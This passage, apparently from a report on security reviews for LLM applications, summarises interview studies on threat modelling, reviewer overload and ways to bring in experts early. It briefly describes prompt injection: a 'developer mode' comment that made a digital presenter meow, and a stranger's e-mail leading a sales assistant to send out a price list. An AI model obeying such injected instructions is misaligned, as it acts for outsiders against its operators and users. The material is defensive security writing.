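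Jones adds that detecting problems early isn't always cheaper. People who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program, and some mistakes appear only when the parts run together.

The expected life of the application also matters. Boehm and Basili estimate that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than low-dependability software, and say the investment pays off for projects with significant operating and maintenance costs, such as a sales assistant that will read customers' mail for years. The investment is harder to justify for a two-week trial on invented data, but the team would need a review before connecting the trial version to a real mailbox.

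## What developers and security staff report

Researchers can't learn from repair records why a team didn't review its design for security before writing code, so they have to ask the people involved. Most of their interviews and surveys are about software security in general, and few cover company teams that build LLM applications.

### When security experts join a project

For *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 developers, architects, project managers and security engineers from 15 companies. They asked how teams choose, build and test features such as login, access control and encryption. All but one participant said their company tries to consider security early, and 17 reported threat modelling, which was usually informal. Only five participants, all in regulated fields such as the car and medical industries,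 mentioned formal methods based on a model of the system.

Participants who thought about security early rarely brought in an expert at that stage. Security engineers with deep expertise came up in only four interviews. These engineers advised developers who approached them and usually also reviewed code. Seven participants described discussions or workshops in which developers and security experts worked out which security features a system needed. These meetings were the closest equivalent to an architecture review in the interviews.

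In other companies, the experts come in after somebody has found a flaw. For *Security Debt in Practice* (2025), Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood interviewed 22 practitioners, eight of them in security roles, across ten countries about vulnerabilities that teams leave unfixed. Five participants had no formal process for dealing with such vulnerabilities. Others reported them to a separate team and did not know whether that team acted promptly.

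Developers who work alone may have no expert to ask. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent Chinese developers of AI agents, only one of whom had a background in security or privacy. Each described the risks of an agent they had built, their safeguards at each stage and the obstacles they faced. They consistently skipped formal risk assessments. The study excluded people who build agents for companies, so it doesn't cover when firms involve their security staff. But small businesses without such staff may be in a similar position to the independent developers.

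Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main survey results cover 86 agents in pilot or production use. Teams handled security largely by restricting how their agents operate. Interviewees reported releasing agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

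Teams seem to make these architectural decisions largely for reliability, which Pan and colleagues identify as the main development challenge. Ten of the independent developers also gave their agents fixed workflows because they worried about model mistakes. Such limits help less against an attacker. The sales assistant needs only a few steps to read a stranger's e-mail and send out the price list, and that e-mail can still arrive when only employees use the assistant.

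Nearly everyone Hermann and colleagues interviewed claimed to address security early, but this finding calls for some caution. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and couldn't check the answers because they had no access to the projects. People may also hesitate to admit insecure practices, and "early" could mean anything from a workshop to a line in a planning document.

### Missing knowledge

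A developer who has never heard of prompt injection has little reason to ask an expert about it. Only one of the 28 independent developers raised it unprompted, comparing it to attacks on databases. Eight recognised that users could attack an agent with carefully worded prompts. One had seen this happen to a digital presenter, which started meowing after a viewer posted a comment that began with "developer mode" and told it that it was a cat and should meow 100 times.

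One in 28 is too small a result to give a reliable percentage. If the 28 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%. They were volunteers, mostly recruited through social media, so the real uncertainty is greater. Still, the result fits the seven-developer survey, in which one developer called prompt injection an eye-opener.

The gap extends beyond people working alone. Eighteen participants in Hermann and colleagues' study said that customers or developers lacked basic security knowledge. Security staff may have gaps too. Interviewers for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) presented five LLM-specific risks to security operations staff in case they did not have them in mind. This was a precaution and did not measure what the staff knew.

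Knowledge of AI security may not be enough to limit outsiders' access to data and models. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners about who could reach their data and models, how much data they used and whether they had seen attacks. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no influence on how much access outsiders had, possibly because somebody else in the company decides about access. The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it may not apply to teams that rent a model and build around it.

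Grosse and colleagues also found that 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Yet at least four in ten of this group took some of that data from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it. The sales department's shared folder has the same weakness because it contains customers' PDFs.

### Deadlines and unclear ownership

Twelve of the 22 practitioners interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues named time pressure as a cause of unfixed vulnerabilities, and eleven named poor or missing security requirements. Fewer mentioned a lack of expertise. Junior and mid-level staff more often pointed to missing expertise or supervision, while senior and security staff pointed to complex code and dependencies between teams. Part of the disagreement over the main barrier may come from these differences in experience and role.

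It is hard to know what a review should protect when a project has no security requirements. In the interviews by Hermann and colleagues, 19 participants said projects usually start without them. One customer "wanted security" for a medical device but could not name an attack, and the device neither communicated nor stored data over a network. Customers also tend to pay for functions first. A developer of real estate software gave the order as "functionality, performance, security."

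Practitioners disagree about whether this order is acceptable. Some of those who spoke to Boufaied and colleagues considered all vulnerabilities equally important, and three would postpone a deadline to fix them. Most would rank vulnerabilities by severity, and three said that priorities depend largely on what the client wants. Those who wanted to treat all vulnerabilities equally were mostly in junior or non-security roles. They may have been stating a principle, since junior developers can seldom move a release date.

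Nine of the independent developers put off security and privacy work until their product had grown or faced a concrete threat. This is understandable for a hobby project with few users, but if the product succeeds, some design options will no longer be available.

Even when there is time for a review, it may be nobody's job to ask for one. Ten of the independent developers placed responsibility on platforms, model suppliers or users. One said that anything on a supplier's platform was the supplier's problem. But 21 of the 28 rarely read documents such as privacy policies before connecting an outside service.

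Zhang and colleagues cite research by Naji and colleagues in which product managers knew about security but assumed that developers or security experts would deal with it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model, with only vague prompts to guide it, or to users who cannot judge the risk. This claim is based on penetration testers' experience, not on a count of teams.

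### Too few reviewers

Even if a company removes all these barriers, its experts may not have time for reviews. The best figures on reviewers' workload come from code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

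The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

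Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The review rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the lowest review rate, the rate dropped below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

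The number of designs probably grows more slowly than the number of code changes, because many changes don't affect the architecture. But the extra work that He and colleagues measured tended to be new features and bug fixes, and a new feature may add a tool or a data source. If security experts respond to overload as the code reviewers did, they will still review a few designs carefully but approve the others without comment.

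He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This should give design reviewers little reassurance, because developers reverse a change when it breaks something, and an e-mail tool that can send messages to any address works as intended until somebody abuses it. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

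### Four ways to involve an expert early

The most direct arrangement is to have a security expert on the team, who hears about the Python runner when someone first suggests it, without anyone having to book a meeting. The evidence for this is limited. Participants in only four of the interviews by Hermann and colleagues described working with such specialists, and the researchers did not compare those participants' projects with others. Most companies could not afford an expert for every team. An expert who helped design the sales assistant would also not be the independent reviewer that NIST's guidance recommends.

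Having a trained developer as the first contact for security questions costs less. Fifteen participants told Hermann and colleagues that some developers specialise in particular security topics and that co-workers turn to these "lighthouses" for help. These reports show that companies find the arrangement workable, but not whether it prevents flaws. A developer who specialises in encryption may also know nothing about prompt injection.

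Training can partly fill that gap, as the one-hour course at New York City Cyber Command suggests. *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of twelve developers before and after security training. The developers wrote part of a web application with an LLM's help, so even a large improvement would be weak evidence that a trained developer can spot a dangerous design.

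A short questionnaire can reserve the experts for risky designs. Suppose a company plans 60 LLM applications a year, 12 of them with a dangerous component, and its only expert has time for 15 reviews. Choosing at random would cover three of the 12 on average:

$$12 \times \frac{15}{60} = 3$$

If a questionnaire flagged nine of the 12 dangerous designs and six harmless ones, the expert could review all 15. The other three dangerous designs would go ahead without review, and their teams might believe that someone had cleared them.

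These numbers are invented, and the case for a questionnaire rests on experience and reasoning. The nearest support comes from He and colleagues, who advise deciding in advance which code changes may skip human review. They based that advice on one company's difficulties and did not test it. The questionnaire's wording would matter a great deal, because few of the independent developers could have answered "Is there a risk of prompt injection?", but any of them could say whether an agent reads messages from strangers. The company could also have the expert review a few randomly chosen unflagged designs each year to estimate how many dangerous ones the questionnaire misses.

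Pre-approved designs let experts do the work once for many teams. Three quarters of the participants in the study by Hermann and colleagues already build on popular frameworks and cloud services, partly for their secure defaults. One participant trusted a provider to follow good practice, then added, "at least that's what I hope". *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* calls for ready-made, hardened sandboxes that developers can use without being experts. Several of the independent developers also wanted security tools they could add with a simple call.

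None of this measures whether approved designs reduce the number of flaws. A standard component can also introduce risks, as happened with the shared cache that Cline got from GitHub's platform. And a ready-made sandbox can't stop a team from copying confidential files into it.

An approved design therefore needs to specify data and permissions as well as components. For the sales assistant, it might allow outside e-mail in the prompt, calculations in a sandbox without internet access, and draft messages that the salesperson has to send. A team that follows the design would need only a quick check by the trained developer. If the team wanted the assistant to send follow-ups overnight, that would fall outside the design and the team would have to call in the expert.
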